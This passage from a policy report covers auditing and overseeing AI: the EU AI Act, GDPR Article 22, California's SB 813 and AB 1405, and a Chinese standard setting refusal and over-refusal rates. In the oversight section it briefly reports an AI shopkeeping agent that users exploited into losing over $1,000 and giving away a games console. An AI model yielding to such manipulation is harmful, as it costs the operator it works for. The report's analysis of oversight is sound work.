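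Two past failures show what can happen when private parties do the checking and the government does too little to check them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave risky securities good ratings. According to Hadfield and Clark, the law shielded these agencies from liability for their errors, and no government body formally oversaw them. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the US aviation authority was badly underfunded, and repeated inspection reports had warned that its oversight was inadequate. Regulatory markets would shift some costs to industry, but Hadfield and Clark stress that the government would still need money, technical staff and the will to revoke a licence.

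They also mention the opposite risk, that legislators might start dictating the details of regulation themselves after a serious accident. Investors who expected this would be less willing to pay for new tools, and companies might take their private regulator less seriously.

### What current law allows

Existing laws let software do much of the work of an audit, but they hold a person or an organisation responsible for the result.

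| Law | Dates | Can a program do the audit? | Who checks the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, self-assessment | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring | Yes, but the provider signs | National market authorities |
| EU AI Act, notified body | Same as for the product | Only as a tool of the body | The national authority that designated it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force since 2018 | Not alone, if the decision seriously affects a person, with exceptions | Data protection authorities and courts |
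| California SB 813 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Only as a tool of an auditor | California's Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Not clear for firms that only sell software | The same agency |

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start later than lawmakers first planned. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, and 2 August 2028 for other high-risk systems.

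Under the self-assessment procedure, the hiring company must verify that its product meets the requirements, but no one has to read every page. The company may use a validator, sign the declaration of conformity and sell the product. It can't blame the validator later, because it is responsible for the declaration. A national authority may examine the product after it goes on sale, and fines for breaking a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A notified body may also use software, but the body must be a legal entity with competent staff, and a national authority designates and monitors it.

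The Act also contains a rebuttable presumption that a product following the official technical standards meets the requirements those standards cover. A pass from a validator does not trigger this presumption. But if a future standard prescribed an automated test, passing it could help a product qualify for the presumption, and the people who wrote the standard would in effect have approved the validator.

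Human oversight is the duty that can be automated least. The Act requires that people can understand a high-risk system's limits, override its output and stop it. A monitoring agent can help them but can't take their place. The duty doesn't seem to cover the validator, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes programs that assess job applicants and borrowers but not programs that assess whether products comply with the law.

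Gardhouse and colleagues consider these oversight rules a poor fit for AI agents, which companies build to work largely without people. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop and lost money. The shop did much better in Anthropic's offices after it was given better models and tools, including a second AI agent as "CEO". But at the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. This is only one case, but it illustrates how an AI supervisor that copes with friendly users may fail with people who try to exploit it.

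Post-market monitoring lends itself to automation. Providers must keep collecting and analysing data on how their product performs after they sell it, and must report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. If a monitoring agent logs an incident on Monday and no employee reads the log until the following month, the company may claim that it wasn't aware until then. Regulators should reject that argument, because accepting it would give companies a reason not to read their logs.

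Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Because the right belongs only to natural persons, an applicant rejected by the hiring program can invoke it, but the hiring company can't invoke it against a regulator's validator. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that an automated credit score can itself count as a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A decision may therefore still count as solely automated if an official routinely approves whatever a program recommends.

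China has gone further than the EU in setting numerical requirements. According to Hadfield and Clark, a Chinese technical standard requires a generative AI model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. A program could easily apply these limits. But the developer must compile the test questions, at least 500 of each kind, so it has some control over how hard the test is.

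California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. An auditor must be a person or an organisation, so a program can't apply. Applicants must describe the technologies and methods they plan to use, but nothing in the text prevents these from being automated.

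No company has to hire such an auditor. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard counts as evidence "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version may have gone further. An unsigned summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a legal presumption that could have protected the developers of certified models. The final wording is safer because a court can consider the quality of the audit. The White House accord that technology companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary, so ignoring it is not itself illegal.

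From 1 January 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, bars anyone from offering or conducting the audits it covers without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. A vendor whose customers run its validator themselves might argue that it conducts no audits and needn't register. The agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, as the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports.

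The rules on independence are weaker than those that worked in Gujarat. Under SB 813, the audited company may choose and pay its auditor, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The auditor would still have reason to worry about losing next year's contract. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The digest of the final law mentions only a ban during the audit.

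Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards audit requirements. If audits become compulsory, their accuracy will matter much more. SB 813 lets the state suspend an auditor for conflicts of interest, false statements or doubtful competence, but it doesn't require auditors to measure how often they are wrong, or the state to re-examine a sample of their verdicts. The Government Operations Agency could still add both requirements when it writes its criteria.
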